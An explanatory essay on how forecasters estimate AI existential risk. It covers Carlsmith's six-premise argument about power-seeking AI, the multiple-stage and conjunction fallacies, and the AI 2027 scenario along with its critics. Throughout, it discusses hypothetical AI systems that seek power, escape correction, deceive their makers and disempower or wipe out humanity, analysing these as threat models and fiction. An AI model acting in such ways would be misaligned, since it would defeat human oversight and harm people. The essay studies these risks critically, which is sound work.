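Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the best-known attempt to apply the chain rule to AI risk. Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set out an argument with six premises, all of which have to come true by 2070, and gave each a probability conditional on the earlier ones. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand what gaining power would let them do. The last two columns of the table below follow from his numbers.

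| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises | All premises true so far | First false premise is this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
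| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5%. He called his numbers unstable and asked readers to hold them very lightly, since the premises were too imprecise for a prediction market. He gave numbers anyway because he thought phrases like "significant risk" would make disagreement harder to discuss.

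In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%, still for 2070. The note announcing the change doesn't break it down by premise, but raising the first five probabilities slightly, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, gives 10.4%.

Open Philanthropy also asked other people to review the argument and give their own probabilities. The twelve original reviewers' estimates ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (the AI safety researcher Nate Soares). Half were 2% or less, and three were 30% or more. Thorstad's figure is so low mainly because he gave the third premise 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%.

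The separate premises help to locate such disagreements. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another reviewer, gave the same probabilities as Carlsmith for the second, third and fourth premises but reached a total of 0.5%, a tenth of Carlsmith's figure. He gave 25% to the systems being feasible by 2070 (Carlsmith gave 65%), 20% to disempowerment (Carlsmith gave 40%), and 50% to disempowerment being a catastrophe (Carlsmith gave 95%). He thought the values of AI systems that escaped correction would probably be only slightly wrong, and might be better than human ones. More evidence about the pace of AI progress could settle the disagreement over feasibility, but not the one over values.

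Public estimates of "p(doom)", an informal term for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe, often come without such a breakdown. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports figures of about 10–25% from interviews with the AI company heads Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk. It splits the probability into four components and reports no known expert estimates for any of them. The estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers can't be substituted, because his premises divide the problem differently.

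### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for dividing an outcome into many required steps, giving each a moderate probability and trusting the tiny product. In one of his examples, from August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, assuming that Trump had to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each. Trump won, which alone doesn't prove that 2% was wrong. But a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than forecasters first thought, so his chances at the fifth should rise.

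To see how large this error can be, suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. The first toss then has a 75% chance of heads. Someone who uses 75% for each of ten tosses will put the chance of ten heads at about 6%. The correct answer is just over 50%, because a two-headed coin always lands heads. Each head makes it more likely that the coin has two heads, so the correct conditional probability of heads on the next toss rises from 75% to 83%, 90%, 94% and on towards 100%.

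Carlsmith's premises may be similarly connected. If the first three came true, people who had expected trouble would have been right three times, and their views on the fourth would deserve more trust. But earlier bad news can also make later bad news less likely. A trillion dollars of damage would alarm governments, and Carlsmith thought the world might then respond well enough to prevent total disempowerment. Conditioning badly on the earlier premises can therefore make an estimate too high or too low.

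Yudkowsky also objects that forecasters tend to avoid extreme probabilities. One who never goes above 90% can't give a ten-step argument more than 35%, however good the evidence for each step. He adds that multiplying leaves out alternative routes. For example, someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in Carlsmith's second premise. Carlsmith accepts this point. He calls his product a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI and would add a percentage point or two to it. Another reviewer, the forecaster Eli Lifland, gave 30% for the six premises and about 35–40% for any existential catastrophe brought about by AI.

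The chain rule holds for any set of events, so none of these objections count against the rule itself. Carlsmith also replies that a short argument can hide how many things have to happen, and that a bias in multiplying doesn't show that guessing the answer directly is better. To check his numbers, he rewrote the argument with fewer premises, and also in terms of things going well. Soares thinks the long list belongs on the optimistic side, because survival requires many things to go right. Anyone who gives catastrophe a 5% probability must give its absence 95%, so if the two framings lead a forecaster to inconsistent answers, at least one answer needs revising.

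*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that a list of routes can mislead in the opposite direction, by making the outcome seem too likely. If each of the five independent routes had a 2% chance instead of 10%, the outcome's probability would be about 10% instead of 41%. Each 10% looks modest on its own, so a reader may accept all five without noticing how high the combined probability is.

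Multiplied and overall estimates can differ. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, put Carlsmith's six premises to its superforecasters, people with strong records on earlier forecasting questions. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports their median probabilities as 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. These multiply to about 0.2%, but the group's median for all six premises being true was 1%.

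That fivefold gap could come from the medians alone, even though it looks like the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 20% and 80%, a second gives them 80% and 20%, and a third gives both 20%. They multiply correctly and get 16%, 16% and 4%, so their median product is 16%. But the median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%.

Comparing one person's numbers avoids this problem. The reviewer Daniel Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He raised the multiple-stage worry and also argued for giving some weight to more pessimistic people, so the gap may have more than one cause. Most of the other reviewers' overall estimates were close to the products of their premise probabilities. They may have conditioned well or simply multiplied.

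How a forecast is calculated can change it more than new evidence does. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026) is a post by an individual forecaster whose estimate a year earlier was 3.38%. The forecaster assigned probabilities to eleven claims, any one of which would avert doom if true, and the resulting estimate rose only from 37.5% to 42.22%. Most of the increase in the final figure came from dropping earlier adjustments and giving 60% weight to a superforecaster median of 0.88%, a weight the forecaster calls largely arbitrary. A weight of 80% would have produced about 9%, so the two decimal places in the title don't mean much.

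### Choosing the steps

Risk analysts in other industries have long had to decide how finely to divide a chain of events. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adapt these analysts' methods to AI, mainly for cyberattacks. They estimate how many attackers there are, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage each success does.

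In an invented example, 100 groups each make five attempts a year. An attempt has to pass four steps with conditional probabilities of 50%, 40%, 50% and 20%, so it has a 2% chance of success. The 500 attempts produce about ten successes a year, each causing $2 million of damage, for a total of about $20 million. Any one attempt will probably fail, but with 500 attempts at least one success is almost certain unless they all fail for the same reason.

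Murray and colleagues see advantages and disadvantages in dividing a chain into many small steps. Small steps are easier for experts to estimate and show where a defence would help most. But a list of specific mechanisms will miss some of the ways real attackers succeed, while an expert judging a whole stage may allow for them without naming them. Experts who estimate narrow steps may also imagine different mechanisms, so that their combined estimates don't describe a coherent attack.

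Their rules for choosing steps deal with much of Yudkowsky's objection:

- Leave out steps that the attack could succeed without, since each would lower the product for no good reason.
- Leave out a step if an earlier one already covers the same way of failing, since the model would count that failure twice.
- Avoid steps where different results would send the attack down different paths.
- Keep a stage whole if choosing its parts would introduce more error than letting experts consider every path at once. This usually applies when data exist on how often the whole stage succeeds.

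The experts give a best guess and a range for each quantity. A computer then draws values from those ranges many times and multiplies each set. The spread of the results shows how much the experts' stated uncertainty affects the answer, but it doesn't reflect any route the model leaves out. Murray and colleagues also model only a small selection of the 560 possible combinations of their example categories of attacker, target and method, and that selection has to represent the rest.

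They acknowledge that there is little data on harm from AI to check such models against. For cyberattacks, they can at least start from past incidents that didn't involve AI, but there is no comparable baseline for losing control of an AI system.

### The likeliest year and the middle year

Dates raise the same issue as stories, because the likeliest single year can be improbable. Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities for the year in which AI systems first carry out most AI research:

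| Year | Probability | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 12% | 20% |
| 2028 | 11% | 31% |
| 2029 | 10% | 41% |
| 2030 | 9% | 50% |
| Later or never | 50% | 100% |

In the invented table, the mode, or most likely single year, is 2027, and the median, the year in which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, is 2030. A writer who wants to set a story in the most likely year will choose 2027. The scenario *AI 2027* also used the most likely year, based on its authors' estimates at the time. But in the table, the event has only a 12% chance of happening in 2027 and an 80% chance of happening later or never.

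The forecaster can therefore set a story in 2027 and tell an interviewer "probably not before 2030" without changing her mind. If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2027, her forecast hasn't failed, since she gave that outcome an 80% probability. Critics who treat the story's date as her median will overestimate her error. She would also be wrong to use her later median to excuse missing a mode she had presented as her main expectation.

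The mode also depends on how the forecaster divides up time. If she assigns 30% to 2031–2040 as a single block, that block becomes the most likely entry, although its years average only 3% each. The median stays at 2030. If half the probability is on "later or never", there may be no meaningful average date, because "never" has no year to average.

### Losing the "if"

Carlsmith gave a 40% probability that nearly all of humanity would be permanently disempowered, provided that his first four premises were true. He gave those four a joint probability of only 13.5%, so the unconditional figure is 5.4%. Quoting him as giving "a 40% chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity" leaves out the condition and overstates his probability more than sevenfold.

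The philosopher Alfred Nordmann described a version of this mistake in *If and Then* (2007), a critique of speculative writing on the ethics of nanotechnology. A writer begins with a technology that might become possible, such as an implant that greatly extends a person's mental abilities, then describes consequences that seem to demand attention now. By the end, readers are discussing how to deal with the implant as if it were on its way, though nobody has given any further reason to expect it. Nordmann thought this wasted ethical concern, which he considered scarce, on imagined problems when real ones needed it.

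Another philosopher, Rebecca Roache, replied in 2008 that avoiding speculative cases would rule out some of the most important work in ethics. An improbable future can deserve attention if a great deal depends on it. But Nordmann's point about the missing condition still holds, because anyone weighing a large possible loss has to multiply it by the probability of the whole chain, including the initial "if".

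Scenarios make it particularly easy to forget that a probability is conditional. A narrative can't repeat its assumptions in every sentence, so a writer who introduces a breakthrough as a possibility in the first chapter will treat it as a fact in the fifth. A reader may find that each later event follows reasonably from the one before and conclude that the ending is likely. The reader may be right about every conditional probability and still have ignored the chance that the breakthrough never happens.

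### Partitions and the "other" category

Probabilities for a set of scenarios must sum to 100% only if exactly one of the scenarios must happen. For any two events, P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B). Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI progress speeds up by 2030, a 40% chance that strict regulation arrives by then, and a 10% chance that both happen. The first two figures sum to 70%, but the chance that at least one of the events happens is 60%, because the sum counts the 10% overlap twice.

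If scenarios cover every possibility and some of them could happen together, their probabilities must sum to more than 100%. Scaling them down to 100% will make at least one of them too low. If the probabilities of overlapping scenarios sum to exactly 100% without scaling, the scenarios must leave some futures out.

One way to build a partition is to ask a series of questions, each dividing only the part that remains. Carlsmith's six premises give seven outcomes, one for each premise that could be the first to fail and one for all six being true. The last column of his table and the final 5.1% sum to 100%. These outcomes classify futures by whether and where his argument fails, so they don't separate safe futures from dangerous ones. The 35% for the first premise being false, for instance, could include a catastrophe caused by less capable AI.

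A list of detailed stories needs an "other" category because the stories cover so little of the future. Suppose a forecaster gives three detailed stories probabilities of 2%, 1% and 0.5%, which leaves 96.5% for "none of these". If a survey asks her to split 100% among the three stories, she can keep their proportions only by answering 57%, 29% and 14%. Those figures assume that one of the three comes true, which she considers very unlikely. A report that prints them without that condition will make a 2% story look more likely than not.

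The "other" category can be small when the named futures are broad. For example, slower, continued and faster AI progress, with firm boundaries between them, cover almost every case except those where the measure of progress breaks down. If a forecaster then narrows the "faster" class by adding a company, a year and a political crisis, the faster-progress futures that don't match all those details must move into "other" or a separate entry.

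An "other" category also leaves room for possibilities a forecaster thinks of later, such as a war that halts chip production, the example used in the comparison with Shackle's potential surprise. She can take the war's probability from "other" and leave the rest of her list unchanged, unless the war gives her a reason to revise it.

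## Why detailed stories about AI seem likelier than they are

A detail that lowers a story's probability can also make the story easier to believe, because it supplies a cause, a motive or a mental picture. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s. Several of their classic experiments involve the kinds of event that fill AI scenarios, such as invasions, elections and economic shocks, though the experiments don't concern AI itself. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 that reached an unusually large audience, is a good case for applying the findings to stories about AI.

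### Forecasters and the invasion of Poland

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The second group gave the higher figure. The table shows this result and two similar ones, using geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.

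| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US and Soviet Union suspend relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and relations are suspended: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |
| 245 students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes such a flood: 3.1% |

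A suspension can't have a probability of 0.14% if an invasion and a suspension together have a probability of 0.47%. The inconsistency is probably larger than the gap between these two numbers. If half of all possible suspensions would happen without an invasion, a 0.47% probability for both events implies 0.94% for a suspension, nearly seven times the first group's average.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are to happen together. An invasion of Poland would quite probably have led to a diplomatic break. That high conditional probability raises the forecaster's estimate for the whole story, even when she knows she is supposed to be judging the chance of both events.

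The same could easily happen with AI. A reader might find it hard to imagine a government taking over a leading AI developer in 2028. If she first reads that foreign spies have stolen the developer's best model, the takeover has a reason and seems much less strange. But the new story requires a theft as well as a takeover, so it can't be more likely than a takeover with or without a theft.

### Details that fit and details that explain

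In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem, Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The researchers asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second is a special case of the first, but 85% chose it. When the researchers described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone got the order right. The students had judged how well each answer fitted Linda's description, and adding feminism made the second answer fit better.

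Training in statistics helped somewhat. When 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated both statements, 36% made the error. But doctors made it even when judging medical cases. Two groups of internists, 103 in all, ranked symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. One patient was a woman with blood clots in her lungs, a condition in which shortness of breath is typical and partial paralysis is very unusual. The list included partial paralysis, and also partial paralysis with shortness of breath. Across five such problems, an average of 91% ranked the pair above the unusual symptom alone.

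Other details make a story seem likelier by explaining its outcome. In one problem, the researchers told 115 students that a Mr F. had been picked at random from a health survey of men. Of these students, 58% thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the researchers moved the age to a second, unrelated man, making the statement "Mr F. has had a heart attack and Mr G. is over 55", the error rate fell to 29%. Neither part had become more or less probable, but the age no longer explained the heart attack.

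Adding a motive has a similar effect. 171 students read about a secretive importer who had been convicted of smuggling and was under police investigation, then ranked possible conclusions of the investigation by likelihood. When the list included "killed one of his employees", 23% ranked this as likelier than his being a drug addict. When the list instead included killing an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50% did. Tversky and Kahneman found that motives raise judged probability most when they explain the act, seem fairly likely in themselves and don't come to mind unprompted.

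An AI scenario usually needs both details that explain an event and details that fit it. A writer who has an AI company hide a safety problem will probably add a close rival to explain the decision and an ambitious chief executive who fits it. These details help the story hold together, but each one can only lower the story's probability.

### Did the forecasters make a mistake?

Some critics think that people in these experiments understood the questions differently from the researchers. Someone who sees "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" might take the first to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. This kind of misreading can't explain the Polish result, because each forecaster saw only one of the two statements. As the online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, nobody had a reason to read the shorter one as "suspension but no invasion".

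Because the experiment used separate groups, no forecaster answered both questions, so none contradicted themselves. The second group may also have learned something useful from the mention of Poland. If the first group hadn't thought of an invasion, they had overlooked a serious way for relations to break down, and their 0.14% was too low. Tversky and Kahneman allow for this, since they think people overestimate events that make good stories, underestimate events that don't, or do both. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was further from the truth.

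A reader who gives a government takeover a 2% chance before reading an AI scenario and 6% afterwards may have been swayed by a good story, or she may have learned about a risk she had missed. Her estimates alone aren't enough to tell which. But if she gives 6% to the scenario's particular takeover and still gives 2% to a takeover of any kind, she has made a mistake, because a particular takeover can't be likelier than a takeover of any kind.

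The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer made the broader objection that many biases of this kind disappear if the questions are about frequencies instead of probabilities, as Collins explains in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman themselves tried several versions of the heart attack question on students with no training in statistics, and their work supports part of Gigerenzer's claim.

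| Question | Students making the error |
|---|---|
| What percentage of men have had a heart attack, and what percentage are over 55 and have had one? | 65% |
| The same, after estimating the percentage over 55 | 31% |
| The same as the first, but asking how many of 100 men | 25% |
| How many of 100 men, after also estimating the number over 55 | 11% |

In 1999, Ralph Hertwig and Gigerenzer also argued that "probable" has several everyday meanings, including "plausible" and "supported by the evidence". In those senses, "feminist bank teller" may well be the better answer, since the description of Linda gives evidence that she is a feminist but none that she is a bank teller.

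That can't be the whole explanation, because people make the same error when they bet. Without using the word "probability", Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a sequence of their choice came up when a die with four green and two red faces was rolled twenty times. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front, so it could never come up without the first. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer one, whose mix of colours is closer to what the die should produce.

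In 2001 Hertwig and Kahneman published a joint test of their disagreement, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They asked how many women fitting Linda's description would belong to each group. Hertwig thought some people had read "bank tellers and feminists" as covering everyone in either category, so he proposed clearer phrases, such as "feminist bank tellers". Asking about frequencies did not by itself remove the error, whichever phrase they used. With Hertwig's phrases, the error disappeared once the researchers removed the unrelated occupations from the list. The two men still interpreted the results differently.

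People judging an AI scenario can imagine 1,000 futures and estimate how many contain the outcome, then how many of those also contain the rest of the story. The evidence suggests that this helps, though not in every format. AI scenarios resemble the format in which it works less well, because their key events are surrounded by many others.

*Naive probability* (2015) attributes to Gigerenzer and others the view that probabilities are frequencies and so don't apply to unique events. On that view, a diplomatic break in 1983 had no correct probability, so nobody could have got it wrong. But inconsistent probabilities can still cost money. Suppose someone buys a ticket for 47 cents that pays $100 if Russia invades Poland and relations are suspended, and sells a ticket for 14 cents that pays $100 if relations are suspended, with or without an invasion. She starts 33 cents down. If both events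 happen, the payouts cancel, and if relations are suspended without an invasion, she owes another $100, so she loses money whatever happens.

### Imagining an outcome and listing its parts

Merely imagining an event can make it seem likelier. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated his chances higher than did those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ. In both experiments, also asking students to explain the imagined event made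 no further difference. Carroll concluded that events seem likelier once they are easier to call to mind.

The football record suggests that imagination does not change every judgement. The students may have had firmer knowledge of how many games a good team usually wins. If so, AI scenarios should influence readers more on questions they know little about, such as what a highly capable AI would want.

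Listing the ways an event could happen has a related effect. *Support Theory* (1994), by Tversky and Derek Koehler, proposes that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some amount of "support", meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

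support for A / (support for A + support for B)

"Unpacking" a description into its parts usually makes it seem likelier, because each part brings to mind evidence that the general description didn't. In one experiment, people put the probability that a random death had a natural cause at 58% on average, but separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%.

Suppose a reader assigns a support of 2 to "AI systems take control from human institutions by 2040" and 8 to "they don't", so her probability of a takeover is 2/10, or 20%. A report then gives her no new evidence about AI but divides the takeover into military, economic and political routes. This raises the takeover's support to 4 and her probability to 4/12, or 33%. If the report had instead listed ways humans might stay in control, and this had doubled the support for that side to 16, her probability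 would have fallen to 2/18, or 11%, on the same evidence.

An author can therefore make either danger or safety seem more likely by choosing which to describe in detail. But in 2004, Steven Sloman and colleagues found that unpacking a category into untypical examples could make people judge it less likely. A list of far-fetched takeover stories might make a takeover seem less likely than no list would, even though a list of examples can't rule anything out.

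### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested what happens when knowledgeable people work through sets of scenarios. In exercises described in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), participants judged the probabilities of possible futures for countries including Canada, where the French-speaking province of Quebec might have seceded. The scenarios led them step by step along different branches. Exactly one of the futures had to occur, so the probabilities should have summed to 100%, but after the scenario exercises they summed to more.

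The effect was strongest among the people Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many different ideas and were usually the better forecasters in his other studies. Hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, changed their minds less. A fox who reads about Quebec leaving Canada can think of reasons why it might, and she can do the same when she reads about it staying. She raises her estimate for each outcome as she reads about it, and nothing prompts her to lower her estimates for the others.

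A team can catch inflated probabilities by adding them up, but scaling them back to 100% doesn't undo the distortion. Suppose a planner starts with 50%, 30% and 20% for slow, steady and fast progress in AI. After a workshop that presents a vivid scenario for each, she gives them 60%, 50% and 40%, which sum to 150%. Dividing by 1.5 yields 40%, 33% and 27%. Fast progress, the least likely of the three, has gained seven percentage points, even though the workshop only made it easier to imagine.

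### What scenarios do well

The same effect can help someone who is too sure of one future. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker, a researcher on scenarios and decision-making, argued that people can use scenarios to counter one bias with another. An executive who gives 95% to business as usual may hardly notice a table of probabilities, but a convincing story about a crisis can make her take the other 5% seriously, or see that it should be 20%. For someone who already gives the crisis 40%, another vivid story about it is more likely to do harm.

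Tversky and Kahneman also accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help to set bounds on its probability, but they object to using scenarios as the main way of estimating it. Many scenario planners wouldn't disagree. In *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems* (2019), Wright, Cairns and colleagues propose six qualities for methods for dealing with complex, disputed problems. The six include challenging people's present thinking without threatening them, acknowledging uncertainty and ending with agreed actions, but not producing accurate probabilities. Wright and colleagues also report a long-standing complaint from business academics that scenario planning is more of an art than a science.

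Writing a scenario can also expose gaps in the writer's view. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on scenario planning at OpenAI and later led the team behind *AI 2027*, gave some examples in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun (2025). While writing a private scenario at OpenAI, he realised that companies a few months behind the leader would have a new reason to demand safety rules. In one of the team's war games, players had advanced AI build reliable lie detectors. Governments could then check each other's compliance with a treaty, and a president could test his own officials for loyalty, which in that game led to a coup and a countercoup. This doesn't make reliable lie detectors likely, but a forecaster who had never thought of them couldn't have considered how they would affect the chances of a treaty.

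Kokotajlo also recommends that two people who disagree each write a dated scenario, however short, and look for where the two diverge. They may agree about the next three years, after which one expects AI to speed up AI research sharply and the other expects gradual economic change. This gives them a specific disagreement to discuss, and they will eventually be able to see whose scenario was closer.

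### What *AI 2027* claimed

*AI 2027* was the first major release of the AI Futures Project, a new non-profit. According to the project's *About Us* page, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a more engaging style. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI systems that take over more and more of its research. China steals one of them, and both countries speed up. By the end of 2027, the company has AI that is better than any human at AI research and is probably working against its makers. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the race continues and AI wipes out humanity. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control of their AI.

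AI 2027 predicts that the effects of superhuman AI over the next decade will exceed those of the Industrial Revolution, and it offers its scenario as a best guess about what superhuman AI might look like. The prediction could be true even if the scenario is wrong.

None of the authors thought events were more likely than not to move as fast as in the story. The year 2027 was meant as the single most likely year (the mode), not the median. Kokotajlo's median for AI of this kind was 2028 when the scenario came out. Lifland later wrote that the story had been at roughly the 80th percentile of his expectations for speed, meaning he saw about an 80% chance of slower progress.

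The AI Futures Project was also more confident about some parts of its story than others. It runs a four-hour tabletop exercise that starts in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The project chose that moment as the last one that felt "anywhere close to a robust prediction". After it, governments would start to consider extreme moves. In more than 30 runs, most ended with superintelligence, but some governments ceded power to the leading company, some games included an invasion of Taiwan and a few ended in a world war. These outcomes show how many different stories that starting point allows, but they aren't evidence of how often each would happen, because the players chose them.

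The published text follows two paths through all this, both in the same confident narrative style. It also has the then vice president, JD Vance, winning the 2028 election, a detail that makes the story easier to picture but less probable. Kokotajlo told Sun that the team was not at all confident that Vance would even run. They had asked people in Washington, found that nobody knew, and picked the best guess.

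### How readers took it

The team said almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. The *New York Times* covered the project under the headline "This A.I. Forecast Predicts Storms Ahead", and Vance said he had read it. Sun describes it as writing that became an event in its own right. She was sceptical of many of its predictions but admired the team for attaching dates that could prove them wrong.

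When Sun asked what people most often misunderstood, Kokotajlo said that some read the scenario as "This is what's going to happen". His impression, which was not based on a survey, was that most readers did not make this mistake. The title, a subject and a year, does little to prevent that misreading.

Readers who know that a scenario is only one of many possible futures can still get its probability wrong. The forecasters in Istanbul presumably knew that an invasion of Poland was one possibility among many, since they gave the invasion and the diplomatic break together a probability of less than 1%. That was still more than three times the probability the other group gave the break alone. From a notice that *AI 2027* is only one possible path, readers can conclude that its probability is below 100%, which most of them will have guessed, but not whether it is nearer to 10% or to one in a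 million.

### Marcus's objection

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus welcomes the scenario's aim of making people take AI's risks seriously, but objects that its force comes from narrative technique. He says the authors chose one nightmare and made it vivid, without seriously analysing alternatives or saying how likely they were. He mentions the Linda problem as a reason to be wary.

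In Marcus's examples of the technique, the story turns to politics at points where the reader might ask how a more powerful system was built, and the president and his advisers receive a briefing about it. Tversky and Kahneman had noted that an analyst can improve a scenario by adding "plausible causes and representative consequences". A president would naturally worry about a dangerous AI, but describing his worry isn't evidence that anyone can build one.

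To show how improbable the story is, Marcus supposes that it depends on eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance. The chance that all eight happen is 0.05⁸, or about one in 26 billion. He calls the 5% figures generous and says he assumes independence for simplicity.

In the story, though, each AI system helps to build the next, so the steps aren't independent. Suppose the first development has a 5% chance, and each of the other seven has a 50% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The probability of all eight is then 0.05 × 0.5⁷, or about 0.04%, which is ten million times Marcus's figure. Everyone in the dispute agrees that the probability is still tiny. Kokotajlo told Sun that the probability of "literally this scenario happening is extremely small".

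They disagree about the chance of broader outcomes, such as AI escaping human control within ten years by any route. Marcus's complaint about missing probabilities has more force here, because the scenario leads readers to worry about all such outcomes, and a probability for the whole group would have been much more informative than one for a single story. An appendix does give probabilities for when superhuman coding will arrive, but Marcus points out that this is only one of the developments the story depends on, and that only one of the appendix's three forecasts put at least a 50% chance on it happening by 2027.

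He also argued that a delay at any step would push back everything after it, so the scenario probably understates the time left by years or decades. That argument concerns dates. Marcus doubted that human-level AI would arrive within three years but wouldn't promise that it was more than ten away, and he thought the world was unprepared for either. His worries were closer to those in the scenario than his talk of asteroids and lottery tickets suggests.

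### The timeline model

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal examined the simulation behind the 2027 date. Sun lists him as a critic of the format because he argued that errors in the model had helped create a dangerous illusion of certainty.

The simulation estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do the coding work of an AI company many times faster and more cheaply than its human staff. One of its two methods used AI's "time horizon", which measures the length of tasks AI can complete. The simulation started with a horizon of 15 minutes, meaning that AI succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. One forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about a month and a half, and another thought it would need ten years.

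Each forecaster gave about 40% probability to a curve on which every doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. In the central case, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. However many doublings there are, their total length can't exceed

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

On this curve, the horizon becomes infinite within 45 months wherever it starts, even if the AI can at first handle only tasks lasting 15 billionths of a second. A curve like this might still be a reasonable approximation for a year or two. But its results depend heavily on the 10%, which the original model treated as certain. They depend surprisingly little on what AI can do today, although measurements of present ability were supposed to be the model's main evidence.

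Titotal also found the arguments for this curve weak. One was that progress had recently sped up, which fits many curves, including a steady one with a faster rate. Another was that the step from one-month to two-month tasks is easier for people than the step from one day to two. He thought the opposite might hold for AI, because the internet has far more worked examples of short tasks than of long ones.

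Lifland read the criticism before it appeared. He agreed with some of it, including that one of the supporting arguments contained an error, and promised to change the write-up. He still disagreed about the general approach, and his updated version of the model allowed for uncertainty about the 10%. Kokotajlo told critics who simply expected slower progress that the authors also expected it to take until after 2027.

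Even a perfect model of superhuman coding would cover only one part of the story. It couldn't show whether AI systems would deceive their makers or how a president would respond. Readers who see careful graphs next to a dramatic narrative may well extend some of their trust in the graphs to the narrative. If the graphs are also flawed, readers trusted them too much to begin with.

### Forecast or fiction?

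Marcus called *AI 2027* a work of fiction. Kokotajlo told Sun that most fiction is dangerous to learn from because it sets out to entertain or prove a point. He said his team instead tried to predict what would happen, working forward one period at a time without a lesson in mind. Five people spent more than half a year on the scenario, and over 100 commented on a draft in December 2024.

These differences give readers some reason to trust the scenario more than a film, but it still works on the imagination as a film does. Kokotajlo says that Alexander's rewriting made the text more entertaining while the events remained the team's best guess. If so, the rewriting didn't change the story's probability but may have made it seem likelier. The research behind the scenario should count in its favour, unlike the quality of the prose, but a reader encounters both at once.

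Kokotajlo agreed with Sun that a chain of dated events can create an illusion of certainty. He proposed writing more scenarios, so that readers would see a tree of possibilities. The AI Futures Project offered $2,500 for any high-quality alternative, but a contest brought in only about 15 entries, most of them poor. He marked down two for plausibility, though he said both could happen. In one, life is normal until a superintelligence suddenly breaks out of its data centre. In the other, a speech by the Pope leads to global government. He treats plausibility as a matter of degree, close to likelihood, rather than just a threshold.

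A larger set of stories would probably make readers less fixed on one of them. Tetlock's experiments suggest that it could also make readers overestimate the likelihood of every story, so each branch would need a probability. Each would also need a label showing whether the authors expect that future or want it. In the same interview, Kokotajlo said that the team was working on two more branches and on a set of policy recommendations, with a scenario to show what following the recommendations would look like. Readers who find that scenario next to endings the authors expect, in the same format, could easily take it for another prediction.

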